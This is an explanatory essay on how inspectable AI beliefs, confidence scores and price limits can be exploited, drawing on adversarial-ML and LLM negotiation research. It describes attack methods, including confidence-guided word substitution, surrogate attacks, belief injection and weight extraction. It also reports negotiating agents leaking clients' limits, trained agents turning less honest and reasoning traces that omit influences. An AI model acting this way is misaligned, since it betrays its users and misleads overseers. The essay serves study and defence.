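# Does making an AI's beliefs inspectable help adversaries exploit it?

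## What can be read from an AI, and how an opponent could use it

An AI system that trades, negotiates or sorts images works from estimates, such as how likely a payment is to arrive, what a picture shows, or how much a rival will bid. Engineers often call these estimates the system's beliefs. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for commitments that rest on evidence and guide later action, without claiming that a language model believes anything the way a person does. A belief in this sense can have a credence, which is the probability the system gives to a claim.

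A belief is legible if someone other than the agent can read it well enough to predict what the agent will do. Developers and regulators want agents to have legible beliefs so that they can find a mistaken or dangerous one before the agent acts on it. But someone who bargains with the agent or wants to fool it can use the same predictions to tailor an offer, a threat or a doctored image to what it believes. Such a move is an exploit if it gains at the agent's expense by using a known feature of the agent's beliefs or of its policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation.

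### Four channels and their readers

A neural network passes numbers through many layers, and the intermediate numbers are its activations. Researchers read them with probes, which are small classifiers trained, for instance, to tell true statements from false ones using only the activations. Li and colleagues review evidence that activations carry signals about truth, even when the model's output is wrong, and about how likely its answer is to be right. They do not think anyone can yet inspect these signals reliably. Belief, intent and obedience to instructions overlap in the same activations, and a small change in context can change the output without a change in belief that an observer could track.

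Language models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, while working towards an answer. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), operators increasingly treat these traces as audit logs, which is unsound if the traces do not reflect the computation. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) covers 11 models whose prompts contained something that could influence the answer. Without instructions to report influences, the models mentioned it in 20.7% of cases on average. When explicitly told to report them, they mentioned it every time. The study concludes that the models can be transparent but are not by default. The 100% figure may overstate their transparency, though, because a model can list what is in its prompt whether or not it affected the answer.

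An AI's confidence carries less information. Outsiders see it as a percentage or hedging phrase in the answer, or as probabilities a service returns with the answer. Many systems use it to decide whether to act on an answer or pass it to a person. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, shows that an attacker can make a confidence signal read from inside the model do the opposite of what it is meant to do, without changing the answer. Reading confidence from a separate model helps only as long as the attacker can't reach that model too.

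Anyone who can follow a simple program's source code can work out its next move, because the code is the policy. The code and weights of a large network give no such readable rule, but they let an opponent run a private copy and test it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that repeated runs on different inputs allow prediction even when nobody can see inside the system.

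What can be read from an AI depends as much on who is reading as on the channel. A developer has the weights and activations, and an auditor has whatever the developer grants. A user normally sees the answer, perhaps with a confidence figure and some of the reasoning. A rival agent sees how the system behaves and anything its owner has published. Security researchers also classify attackers by their access. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) distinguish white-box attackers, who have the model's parameters, from black-box attackers, who can only send it inputs and observe the outputs. An attacker with neither kind of access can still train a surrogate, a stand-in model built on the same public data, and prepare the attack against that. Keeping the weights secret therefore doesn't keep a model's behaviour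 private. Fenaux and colleagues regard surrogate attacks as the most realistic threat, since companies guard their weights and can limit the number of queries.

Li and colleagues propose a system that deliberately adds a channel for reading an AI's beliefs. It stores each belief as a written record with five entries: its strength, its uncertainty, the evidence for it, the reliability of the source, and a score for how vulnerable the belief is to manipulation. A checking step called a cognitive firewall then blocks any large change of belief that relies on a vulnerability and has little supporting evidence. This is close to ideal for an overseer, but an opponent who got hold of the records could use the fifth entry to rank the beliefs by how easy they are to manipulate. Li and colleagues discuss misuse, mainly the danger that such a system would record how easily its *users* can be swayed.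 A record of the agent's own vulnerabilities creates the same danger for the agent.

### The policy, the private fact and the coin

An agent can be transparent about at least three things. The first is its policy. The second is private information, meaning facts about its situation, limits or beliefs that the other side does not know. The third, if its policy includes chance, is how a particular random choice came out.

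The game of matching pennies shows why it matters whether an opponent can read an AI's policy or the particular choice that policy produces. Two players each turn a penny to heads or tails in secret and then show them. If the pennies match, the player called Even wins a penny from the other; if they differ, the player called Odd wins one. Suppose an AI plays Odd and announces that it will toss a fair coin every round. This gives Even no advantage, because whether it plays heads or tails, it wins half the time and loses half the time, for an average of zero. But if the AI also shows each coin before Even moves, Even can copy it and win every round.

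Publishing the policy gave the opponent no advantage only because the policy was a good one. If the AI had announced that it would play heads 60% of the time, Even would have played heads in every round and won an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 pennies a round. People who try to play at random tend to switch sides too often, which a skilled opponent can also exploit.

The general result behind the example is John von Neumann's minimax theorem. It concerns zero-sum games between two players, in which one side's gain always equals the other's loss. Write A for the table of payments to the first player, and x and y for the probabilities with which the two players choose among their moves. The theorem states that

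$$\max_x \min_y x^{\top} A y = V = \min_y \max_x x^{\top} A y.$$

On the left, the first player commits to a mix x and the opponent, knowing it, picks the reply that hurts the first player most. On the right, the opponent commits first and the first player replies. Both orders give the same number V, the value of the game, so a player who has found the best mix loses nothing by announcing it. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, describe V as an amount each player can secure even when the other knows the strategy.

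Their example is a betting game. A hider puts either one coin in his left hand or two in his right, and a chooser picks a hand and keeps what she finds. The hider's best strategy is to pick at random, using his left hand two-thirds of the time. If he tells her these odds, she still wins an average of 2/3 of a coin whether she picks left (2/3 × 1) or right (1/3 × 2). If she could see which hand he had filled, the same strategy would cost him an average of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3 coins a round, twice as much.

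Attacks on image classifiers closely resemble matching pennies. The attacker changes a picture too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. The defender runs either an ordinary model or one hardened against such attacks, and the attacker chooses which kind to use as a surrogate, the stand-in model on which the attack is prepared. Fenaux and colleagues tried nine attacks across 181 models and found that attackers do better when they match the defender's choice. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, attacks prepared on ordinary surrogates reduced the accuracy of ordinary targets by 49.2 percentage points more than attacks prepared on the most effective hardened surrogate. Against hardened targets, attacks prepared on even the least effective hardened surrogate reduced accuracy by 4.6 points more than those prepared on ordinary ones.

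A defender who varies between the two kinds of model can publish the odds of running each, but announcing which kind is running today lets an attacker choose an attack to suit it. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that revealing this one fact can sometimes be enough to damage security. It does no damage when one kind of model holds up better whatever the attacker does, because the defender should then always run that kind, and the attacker could have guessed as much.

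Private information can lose its value when an opponent learns it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and two players each search one. If exactly one player picks the right place, that player takes the whole treasure. Otherwise each gets half, even if both pick the wrong place. If neither knows where the treasure is, each expects half. If only one knows, she always finds it but has to share it half the time, so she expects three quarters. If the other player learns the location too, she loses that extra quarter and expects half again.

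An agent can reveal such a secret by acting on it, even if nobody inspects the agent. In another game from Karlin and Peres, a coin toss selects one of two payoff tables. Only the first player learns which, and she must move first. If she plays the best row of whichever table applies, her opponent can infer the table from her move, and she averages 1.5. If she ignores what she knows, she averages 2.5. Karlin and Peres compare her position to that of the Allies in the Second World War, who had broken the German Enigma cipher and had to think hard before acting on what they read.

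The minimax guarantee does not extend to most of commercial and political life. *Why you should minimax in two-player zero-sum games* points out that the argument fails in games with more than two players, or where one side's gain need not be the other's loss, because the opponent is then no longer simply trying to minimise the agent's reward. A buyer and a seller, for example, can both profit from a deal. In such games, a known policy may badly harm the agent, as when others know it gives in to threats, or may help it, as when the policy makes the agent's promise credible.

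### Kerckhoffs's principle

In the nineteenth century, cryptographers settled on a similar division between what to publish and what to hide. August Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published six rules for military ciphers in 1883. As Petitcolas (2023) explains in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, the rule now named after Kerckhoffs is that a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of keys, and its designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge. Another rule is that users must be able to change the keys easily. Petitcolas concludes from these two rules that every secret is a place where a system can break, so a system should have few secrets and be able to replace them quickly.

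Hiding how a system works helps a little, because an attacker must first work it out. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) grant this in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, but they object to relying on secrecy because it creates false confidence and shuts out researchers who would otherwise have found and reported flaws.

Machine learning researchers have adopted the principle with few changes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, asks testers to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The defence can include a secret if its owner can easily replace it and the attacker cannot extract it. It can also use randomness drawn fresh each time the model runs, provided that the distribution is public, just as a player in matching pennies can reveal that the coin is fair but must hide the result of the toss.

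*ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) measures a small example of a defence that uses no secret. The attacker shares a reprogrammable chip with someone else's neural network and infers from the chip's power consumption what images the network is processing. The defence disturbs the power signal by a fixed, public rule. At its strongest setting, it held one of the attacker's models to 45.5% accuracy, but retraining the model on data disturbed by the same rule brought accuracy back up to 56.5%. The paper classes such a fixed rule as obfuscation and predicts that a new secret pattern for every run would hold up better.

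An agent's private facts fit this scheme badly because they cannot be replaced once they leak. A cipher clerk who loses a key can issue a new one, but a buyer who has revealed that it will pay at most 80 cannot issue itself a new limit. Similarly, an agent that reports its credences honestly cannot change a credence of 0.8 unless the evidence changes. If a probe or a reasoning trace reveals these facts, they are not safe from extraction either.

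### A wrong belief and a known limit

Suppose an AI buys any bet priced below what it expects the bet to pay. This rule can be public, in which case the AI's credence acts like a cryptographic key, because an opponent needs only the credence to work out which bets the AI will buy.

A ticket pays 100 if some event occurs and nothing otherwise. The AI's credence in the event is 0.8, so it will pay up to 80. A seller who knows this credence, and knows that the real chance is 0.5, asks 79. The AI accepts, expecting to gain 1. The ticket pays out 50 on average, so the seller gains 29 on average and the AI loses 29.

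The seller knew from the true chance that any price above 50 was profitable, and from the AI's credence how far above 50 to go. A seller who knew only the chance might have asked a cautious 60 and made 10. The AI's error made it exploitable, and being able to read that error was worth another 19 to the seller. The same method works in reverse against an AI whose credence is too low. At 0.2, it will sell the ticket for 21, and the buyer gets something worth 50.

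The standard protection is calibration. An agent is calibrated if about 80% of the claims to which it gives a credence of 0.8 turn out true, and likewise for every other credence. Suppose a seller offers such an agent tickets that each pay 100 if a claim with credence 0.8 is true. If the seller is no better informed than the agent, knowing the agent's exact credences doesn't help the seller pick out the tickets that won't pay. Over many tickets bought at 79, the agent collects 80 per ticket on average, so the seller loses money.

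The condition on the seller is essential. Suppose an agent assigns a credence of 0.8 to each of ten events, and eight occur. The agent is perfectly calibrated over the ten, but a seller who knows which two will fail can offer tickets on only those two, and the agent will pay 158 for nothing. A wiser agent would treat the offer as evidence and lower its credence when a well-informed stranger seems keen to sell. But this caution can also lead it to refuse good deals. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with the economist George Akerlof's example of used cars, where a buyer who cannot trust the seller's word about a car's condition may turn down a good one.

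An opponent might also create the false belief before exploiting it. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that language models' latent beliefs shift readily with cues in their context, and warns of "belief injection", in which an attacker builds a context that overrides the model's existing knowledge. The study adds that its observations are far from enabling stronger attacks and more likely explain existing ones. The ticket seller can't exploit a credence that starts at a correct 0.5, but a view of the activations would show whether a particular text had raised it to 0.8.

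Revealing its limit can hurt an AI even when its beliefs are accurate. Suppose the true chance is 0.8, both sides know it, and the seller needs cash badly enough to sell the ticket for 50. Any price between 50 and 80 leaves both better off. A seller who is unsure of the AI's limit has to weigh a higher price against the risk of a refusal, and Hammond and colleagues identify this trade-off as the basic reason bargaining under uncertainty goes wrong. A seller who knows the limit can ask 79 and wait. The AI then gains only 1 of the 30 that the two could have shared, and better calibration would not have increased its gain. Hiding the limit would help, as would being able to refuse a deal within it.

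This all assumes that the seller has read the AI correctly. If a probe shows 0.8 but the AI acts on 0.6, it will refuse the price of 79. Inaccurate readings therefore hinder both the attacker and the overseer, though perhaps not equally. The seller learns of the error at once and can try 70, while an overseer who trusts a false reading may not discover the error until the system does something harmful.

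### What the openness is worth

Making beliefs inspectable also has benefits, the most direct of which is oversight. Li and colleagues tested a prototype of their belief records on 1,013 cases designed to elicit deception from a model. Another model rated 67.92% of the plain model's responses unsafe, against 8.19% with the records and the firewall in place, and the system wrongly blocked 1% of harmless cases. On 400 cases in which an attacker tries to make an agent pick a malicious tool, the rate fell from 6.5% to zero. These early results come from the system's own designers, and the tests did not include an attacker who could read the records.

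Openness can also give people a good reason to trust a system they will never examine themselves. Hall and colleagues have in mind technologies such as banking and automated decision-making, which the people affected do not understand and cannot realistically avoid. Their trust depends on other people being able to check the system and actually doing so. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if somebody studies it and the developers fix the flaws found. By convention, security researchers who find a flaw tell the developer first and the public later, after there has been time to fix it. An auditor could similarly see an AI's beliefs well before any rival does.

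Some deals fail because one side can't prove what it knows. The owner of a good used car, for example, may want to show its true condition but be unable to convince the buyer. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI agents may be better able than people to solve this problem, because software can be open to inspection in a way that a human mind can't. They cite work by DiGiovanni and Clifton on agents that reveal private information only if doing so will not leave them worse off, which makes new efficient agreements possible. Agents that can read each other's code could in theory go further and base their trust on what they find, although Hammond and colleagues knew of no practical application as of 2025.

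## Bargaining agents whose price limits are known to the other side

The ticket seller in the last section knew the most the AI would pay and asked for nearly all of it. That limit is the AI's reservation price, the worst price a buyer or seller would still accept. How much a seller gains from knowing it, and how much the buyer loses, depends on the bargaining rules.

### A single offer

Suppose a seller has an item that cost it nothing. It names one price, the buyer accepts or refuses, and the bargaining ends. The buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. If the seller can't see the limit and asks for p, the buyer accepts with probability (100 − p)/100, so the seller earns on average

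$$p \times \frac{100-p}{100}.$$

The seller's expected earnings are largest at p = 50, where they equal 25. The buyer accepts that price half the time. Its limit averages 75 when it accepts, so it gains an average of 25 when it buys and 12.5 across all negotiations.

A seller that can see the buyer's limit always asks for just under that amount. The buyer always accepts but loses almost all of what it gained when its limit was hidden, while the seller averages 50. Their combined gain rises by a third, from 37.5 to 50, because the seller no longer loses the buyers whose limits are below 50.

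The seller profits from knowing the buyer's limit only because the seller makes the offer. If the buyer made the single offer instead, and knew that the item had cost the seller nothing, it would offer almost nothing whether or not the seller knew its limit.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) cites a 1984 result by William Samuelson in which an informed party can use take-it-or-leave-it offers to capture most of the surplus (the gap between the buyer's limit and the seller's). It also cites a 1983 proof by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite that when both limits are private, no voluntary trading scheme that makes honesty worthwhile can guarantee that every beneficial trade happens. Hiding limits can therefore prevent some beneficial trades, even when it protects one side.

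### Agents that knew the limit and earned less

Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested the prediction about informed parties on five language models, each of which played both buyer and seller. The agents bargained over ten cheap goods. For a kilogram of rice, for instance, the seller's limit fell between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00, so a deal was always possible. In each of up to six rounds, both sides simultaneously named a price and sent a message. They traded at the midpoint if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, and both got nothing if six rounds passed without a deal.

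The experiment had four conditions: both agents knew both limits, only the buyer did, only the seller did, or neither knew the other's. An agent that didn't know the other side's limit still knew the range it came from. Each model played 80 negotiations in each condition.

One can measure the effect of revealing an agent's price limit by comparing negotiations in which neither side knew the other's limit with otherwise identical ones in which one side did. The table gives the exposed party's average share of the surplus in both cases.

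| Model | Buyer's share, both limits hidden | Buyer's share, seller knows buyer's limit | Seller's share, both limits hidden | Seller's share, buyer knows seller's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.7% | 70.1% | 47.3% | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.7% | 69.4% | 45.8% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.0% | 66.1% | 51.0% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.0% | 59.2% | 56.0% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.4% | 58.3% | 59.6% | 64.3% |

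The party whose limit was known to the other side did better in all ten cases, by 5 to 21 percentage points. Being exposed also helped when that party knew the other side's limit. Sonnet buyers that knew the seller's limit took 31.8% of the surplus when their own limit was hidden and 51.9% when the seller knew it too. The agents reached a deal at least 97.5% of the time in every condition, so revealing limits could have prevented very few failed deals.

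Miceli-Barone and colleagues trace the reversal to the opening offers. A buyer that knows only the seller's range typically opens about a fifth of the way up from the bottom, which for rice is around $1.38, a price many sellers could not accept. Uninformed buyers opened beyond the seller's true limit in 66% of negotiations and uninformed sellers opened beyond the buyer's in 71%, compared with 5–7% for agents that knew both limits. The uninformed agents then made large concessions, but their opening offers were so extreme that they still finished ahead. Their ignorance acted like a commitment to a tough position, which the researchers compare to the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that weakness in bargaining is often strength.

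The informed agents opened slightly more gently than they did when both sides knew everything, and they conceded more. Sellers' last offers were worse for themselves by 13% of the surplus, and buyers' by 21%. They don't seem to have conceded out of generosity. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, scored their honesty at 1.0 to 1.3 on a scale where 0 is outright lying, 1 is misleading but technically true, and 4 is helping the other side at one's own expense. One Sonnet seller with a limit of $1.29 proposed $1.95 as a fair price.

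The messages mattered less than the offers. When the researchers removed the messages from GPT-5.2's negotiations, the uninformed buyer kept about half of its advantage and the uninformed seller kept most of its advantage.

These results may not generalise far. Every model bargained only against itself, and the price ranges never overlapped, though real ones might. Qwen3-8B, an older and smaller model that the researchers used for training experiments, did not show the reversal.

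An agent that knows the other side's preferences over a whole contract has more to work with than one that knows only a price limit. It can concede terms it cares little about and ask for something valuable in return. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, warranty and colour. Each agent had its own weights for these terms. In some conditions, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, but never its walk-away point. The main experiment used Qwen3-235B, with 100 negotiations per condition.

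Here too, agents did better when the other side knew their limits, at least when they were buyers. On a scale where 0 is an agent's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal contract, buyers averaged 0.650 and sellers 0.446 when neither had the list. When only the seller had the list, the buyers' average rose to 0.719, the sellers' fell to 0.402, and the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 22%. Giving the list only to the buyer hardly changed either side's result.

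The informed agents understood the list. Cosentino and colleagues used another language model to extract the agents' beliefs about the other side from their reasoning traces, and by the middle of a negotiation more than 70% of the informed buyers' stated beliefs were correct. The agents then used this knowledge to accommodate the other side. When they moved towards something the other side wanted, they usually gained nothing or lost ground on their own top priorities. When only one side was informed, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. The final price depended far more on the first price mentioned than on how much either agent cared about price.

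An overseer reading those traces would have learned quite accurately what an agent believed about its opponent, but might still have mispredicted the agent's next offer. Cosentino and colleagues also had the agents write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they would ask for. This made individual offers look more strategic, but agreements were no more efficient, and in negotiations where both sides were informed, the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%.

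The lists did have some joint value. When both sides had a list, their contracts came closer to the efficient frontier, where neither side can gain unless the other loses. The average distance from the frontier fell from 0.084 to 0.053.

### Bargaining skill or something more lasting

An owner has little reason to worry about revealing a price limit if the other side's agent can't profit from knowing it. But in the experiments so far, the informed agent had to hold a position over several rounds, while in the simple theory it only has to offer one well-chosen price.

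In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including newer ones such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, under both kinds of rule. A buyer and a seller took turns over two, four or six messages. The last message could only accept or reject, so with two messages the first was a take-it-or-leave-it offer. For comparison, the researchers told both agents only whether a profitable price existed.

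When the negotiation had two messages and the seller moved first, learning the buyer's exact limit raised the seller's average gain in all ten models, whether or not the buyer also learned the seller's cost. When the buyer moved first, a seller that alone had exact information did no better, or did worse, in nine of the ten. GPT-5.1 came very close to the theory. When both sides had exact information, its sellers took 97.3% of the surplus if they made the offer and 0.4% if they received it. With the vaguer information, they took 68.8% and 27.4%.

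Longer conversations led to more even splits for most models. Erdogan and colleagues score each outcome from 0 (no deal, or a completely one-sided one) to 1 (an equal split). Among Opus 5.5's agreements under exact information, the average score rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six. Grok 4.7 was an exception. Even with six messages, its sellers took 98.7% when they started and 17.4% when they didn't.

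Current models can evidently use a known limit when doing so takes one calculation. Most lack the persistence to use it over several rounds, but training can supply that. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, with its own profit as the reward, using two different algorithms. In one set of runs, the model learned to buy from a seller whose limit it could see. In a later test, the trained buyers took 65–74% of the surplus in completed deals when they knew the seller's limit and 43–53% when they didn't. Before training, the same model had taken 31–44% with that knowledge and 34–39% without it, so the knowledge had helped it little or not at all.

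Training the seller mostly made it demand more from every buyer. Trained sellers took more than 90% of the surplus in completed deals whether or not they knew the buyer's limit. With one training algorithm, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, and untrained buyers lost money by accepting it. The sellers also lost deals, and when they knew the buyer's limit, the agreement rate fell by 13 percentage points with one algorithm and 28 with the other.

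Honesty scores fell by about 0.35 points for trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for trained sellers, although deception was not part of the reward. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, prices shifted in the seller's favour and fewer negotiations ended in a deal.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that bargaining strength is easy to change. It reports 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, with each side's price limit hidden from the other. The most successful model opened far from its limit and then conceded in measured steps, which won it the largest share of the surplus and the most deals. Fine-tuning a smaller model on example negotiations roughly doubled its share of the surplus, but it closed fewer deals.

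In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) paired a buyer that had private information about demand with a seller that did not. The buyer's average share ranged from 40% with OpenAI's models on both sides to 70% with Alibaba's. But the split depended most on how patient the prompt told the agent to be, which an owner can change by rewriting a sentence.

A benchmark with a scripted opponent gives an idea of how much an agent could lose if the other side fully exploited its price limit. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) presents SovereignNegotiation-Bench, in which an agent acts for a person in disputes over refunds and bills or in private sales. The opponent follows fixed rules, and if the agent reveals its limit, the opponent offers exactly that amount and never improves on it. A simple rule-based agent that didn't reveal its limit secured an average of 70% of what a faithful agent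 could have won. The same agent secured nothing when it added one sentence stating its limit.

That zero follows from the script, and Liu describes the opponent as harsher than today's language models. It is a worst case, like the single-offer seller. Liu also added the disclosing sentence to the first message of two real language models. In cases where the model had not disclosed its limit in the original run and both runs ended in a deal, adding the sentence reduced the model's gain by 30–32% of the available surplus.

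Ignorance would protect an exposed agent against a skilled opponent if the agent were bound to its opening demand, but these agents are not. A rice buyer that opens at $1.38 with a limit of $2.60 is better off paying $2.50 than going without, and an opponent that knows this can hold at $2.50 and wait. Waiting might well have worked against the uninformed agents studied by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, since they conceded more than agents that knew both limits. The weak exploitation in these experiments therefore seems to result mostly from current models' habits. The right to make the final offer is a more durable protection, because under a single-offer rule even a perfectly informed opponent can only accept or refuse.

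Better exploitation would not necessarily increase total surplus as the simple theory predicts. Erdogan and colleagues also ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price at the same time. When everyone saw everyone's exact limits, and not just their ranking, sellers asked for more in all ten models and buyers offered less in nine. Many profitable trades then failed because the buyer's price was below the seller's. For Opus 5.5, the gains from trade fell from 94.6% of the maximum to 64.1%. In a smaller test on four models, showing exact limits only to the sellers raised the sellers' share, and showing them only to the buyers lowered it. Both sides pressed their advantage at once in the auctions where everyone saw the limits, whereas only one side can do so in the single-offer game.

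### How limits leak

To bargain well for someone, an agent needs to know that person's price limits. Erdogan and colleagues describe a week-long experiment at Anthropic in December 2025, in which about seventy people told Claude agents what they wanted to trade and at what prices. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. Agents like these hold their users' limits as plain text, and an opponent can learn a limit most easily if the agent states it.

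Liu found that models bargaining for a user often tell the other side the user's limit. Seventeen open-weight models did this at rates ranging from 2% to 80% of episodes, and all but one disclosed the limit more often than they agreed to a deal that broke it. In one negotiation over a telecoms bill, a Gemma model asked for a $165 credit and warned that its client would file a complaint unless she got at least $145. The opponent settled at $145. The model seems to have meant the $145 figure as a threat, but stating it revealed the smallest credit its client would accept.

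An agent that never states its price limit can still reveal it through its offers. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, gives the example of a woman whose agent negotiates her health insurance with a secret budget of $3,000. The agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The shrinking steps suggest a ceiling close to $3,000, and encrypting the budget would not hide this pattern.

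Rani's simulated buyers follow a fixed rule. If s is the starting figure, θ the secret limit and T the number of rounds, the offer in round t is

$$s + (\theta - s)\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where α sets how quickly the buyer concedes. With α = 1, a buyer that starts from 2,000 and has a limit of 3,000 moves up in three equal steps. Anyone who knows the rule and sees offers of 2,333 and 2,667 can work out the limit before the last round.

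Rani trained three kinds of prediction model on such negotiations, with limits between $2,000 and $8,000. The models estimated the limit to within 5% of the range in 82–83% of cases, compared with about 10% for always guessing the middle. Their accuracy is this high partly because the data are synthetic and every buyer's offers approach its exact limit by the final round. A language model's concessions are probably less regular. But many automated negotiators follow a formula, and an opponent could learn that formula through repeated negotiations.

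### Hiding the limit, and what it costs

Rani proposes adding random noise to each offer as a defence. The noise is large in the early rounds and shrinks as a deal approaches, and a final check stops any offer from exceeding the limit. The rule for adding noise can be public as long as the agent draws new noise for each offer.

The aim is differential privacy, a standard from the study of databases. For any two nearby limits θ and θ′, and any set S of possible offer sequences, it requires that

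$$\Pr[\text{offers in } S \mid \theta] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{offers in } S \mid \theta'] + \delta.$$

When ε and δ are small, the two limits produce almost the same offers, so it is hard to tell from the offers which limit the agent has. Rani concedes that the total ε may be large in practice, which weakens the guarantee, and therefore also relies on the measured results of attacks.

The noise reduced the three models' accuracy to between 33% and 40%. These models had learned from buyers without noise, so unfamiliar data may explain some of the drop, but one that adapted to the noisy offers reached only 34%. None of the attackers took part in the bargaining, whereas a real opponent could make offers to test where the limit lies.

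With the defence in place, the success rate fell from 97.0% to 90.4%, and negotiations took about 1.4 times as long. The study reports a slight improvement in what it calls Nash surplus, from 0.890 to 0.908, but it defines this as the final price divided by the buyer's limit, so a higher figure is worse for the buyer. A buyer with a limit of $5,000 would on average keep $460 of it, down from $550. At the highest noise level, the ratio reached 0.954 and the buyer would keep only $230. Adding noise is worthwhile only if an opponent who knew the limit would have taken more than the buyer loses through the noise, and tests against a passive attacker can't measure how much such an opponent would take.

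The check on offers is also a weak point, because a buyer whose noisy offers keep stopping at the same ceiling reveals that ceiling. Rani recommends a public ceiling above the true limit, and the formal guarantee depends on this. But the noise could then push an offer past what the buyer can afford.

Noise doesn't protect an agent that states its limit in a message. Liu tried three ways to make one model, Qwen3.5-9B, a more faithful representative. A prompt from an earlier benchmark reduced breaches of duty, but it also cut the agreement rate from 59% to 26%, and the share of negotiations that ended correctly and without a breach fell by 7 points. The other two methods, a checklist of duties in the prompt and a code check on binding steps, produced no significant improvement. The code check couldn't prevent disclosures because it didn't scan the messages.

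Training has worked better. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a second language model try to reconstruct the user's private facts from an agent's reply. They rewarded the agent for progress on its task and penalised it for whatever the second model recovered. Leakage is the share of private facts recovered, weighted by how damaging each fact is.

| Model | Leakage before training | Leakage after training | Task score before | Task score after |
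|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 19.0% | 52.5% | 59.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 5.6% | 58.1% | 62.8% |
| Marin-8B | 56.6% | 13.0% | 51.5% | 62.5% |

Without this training, GPT-5.5 leaked 19.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 leaked 11.3%. Prompting for loyalty nearly halved Llama's leakage but did not change Marin's.

An agent could also protect its user by lying, which would make it less trustworthy to everyone else. Huang and colleagues checked for this in samples of 500 replies from each model before and after training. At most 3.1% of the replies contained false or misleading statements, and the rates were similar before and after. Most of the reduction in leakage also carried over to an opponent that the agents had never faced in training. But the leakage measure covers one reply at a time, so an agent could pass the test and still reveal its limit through a series of offers.

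Huang and colleagues limit this secrecy to facts the user is entitled to withhold. Legal duties to disclose take precedence, and the benchmark excludes cases where they apply. The reward penalises only what the other party can work out, so an agent trained this way could in principle remain completely open with its user or an auditor.

Exact limits can be useful to a neutral mediator. Erdogan and colleagues had agents swap resources under three levels of disclosure. In one comparison covering four models, agents that negotiated directly created more value when they knew only how the other side ranked the resources than when they knew its exact valuations. The researchers then gave the same information to a mediator, a third copy of the model instructed to maximise the total gain. It proposed a trade, which both agents had to accept. The mediator did best with the exact valuations, coming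 close to the maximum gain. With less information it did worse than direct negotiation, since it could not ask questions. A mediator's proposals also reveal something about the valuations behind them, so agents that used the same mediator repeatedly might begin to infer each other's limits.

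## A model's stated confidence used to guide an attack

A classifier, which sorts inputs into fixed categories, can reveal its weak points if it reports its confidence in each answer. An attacker makes small changes to an input, keeps those that lower the confidence, and repeats this until the classifier gives a wrong answer.

### From guessing to searching

Suppose a service labels film reviews as positive or negative and states its confidence. An attacker wants it to label a positive review as negative, and tries replacing one word at a time with a synonym.

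| Word replaced | Answer | Confidence in "positive" | Attacker's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Positive | 92% | |
| First | Positive | 93% | Undo |
| Second | Positive | 86% | Keep |
| Third | Positive | 88% | Undo |
| Fourth | Positive | 67% | Keep |
| Fifth | Negative | 41% | Stop |

An attacker who saw only the answers would read "positive" five times and not know which changes to keep. If five words have ten synonyms each, there are 11⁵ − 1 = 161,050 ways to alter the review. An attacker who sees the confidence can decide whether and how to replace one word before moving to the next, which takes at most 50 tries. This search can miss changes that work only in combination, but it makes the problem small enough to attempt.

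Many machine learning services once returned a probability with every answer, which made such searches easy. The probabilities also helped people copy models. In logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, the probability p of a label depends on the input's features x through

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b.$$

Each answer gives the attacker one linear equation in the weights w and the constant b. With n features, n + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for all of them. This method doesn't work on large networks, but an attacker training an imitation still learns more from their probabilities than from labels alone. Researchers also used probabilities to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data, since models tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on.

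Providers have since restricted access to these probabilities. *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that services returning only text are increasingly common, in some cases as a deliberate precaution. At the time of the paper's tests, Anthropic's service gave no probabilities for its Claude models, while OpenAI's still provided them for GPT-4o.

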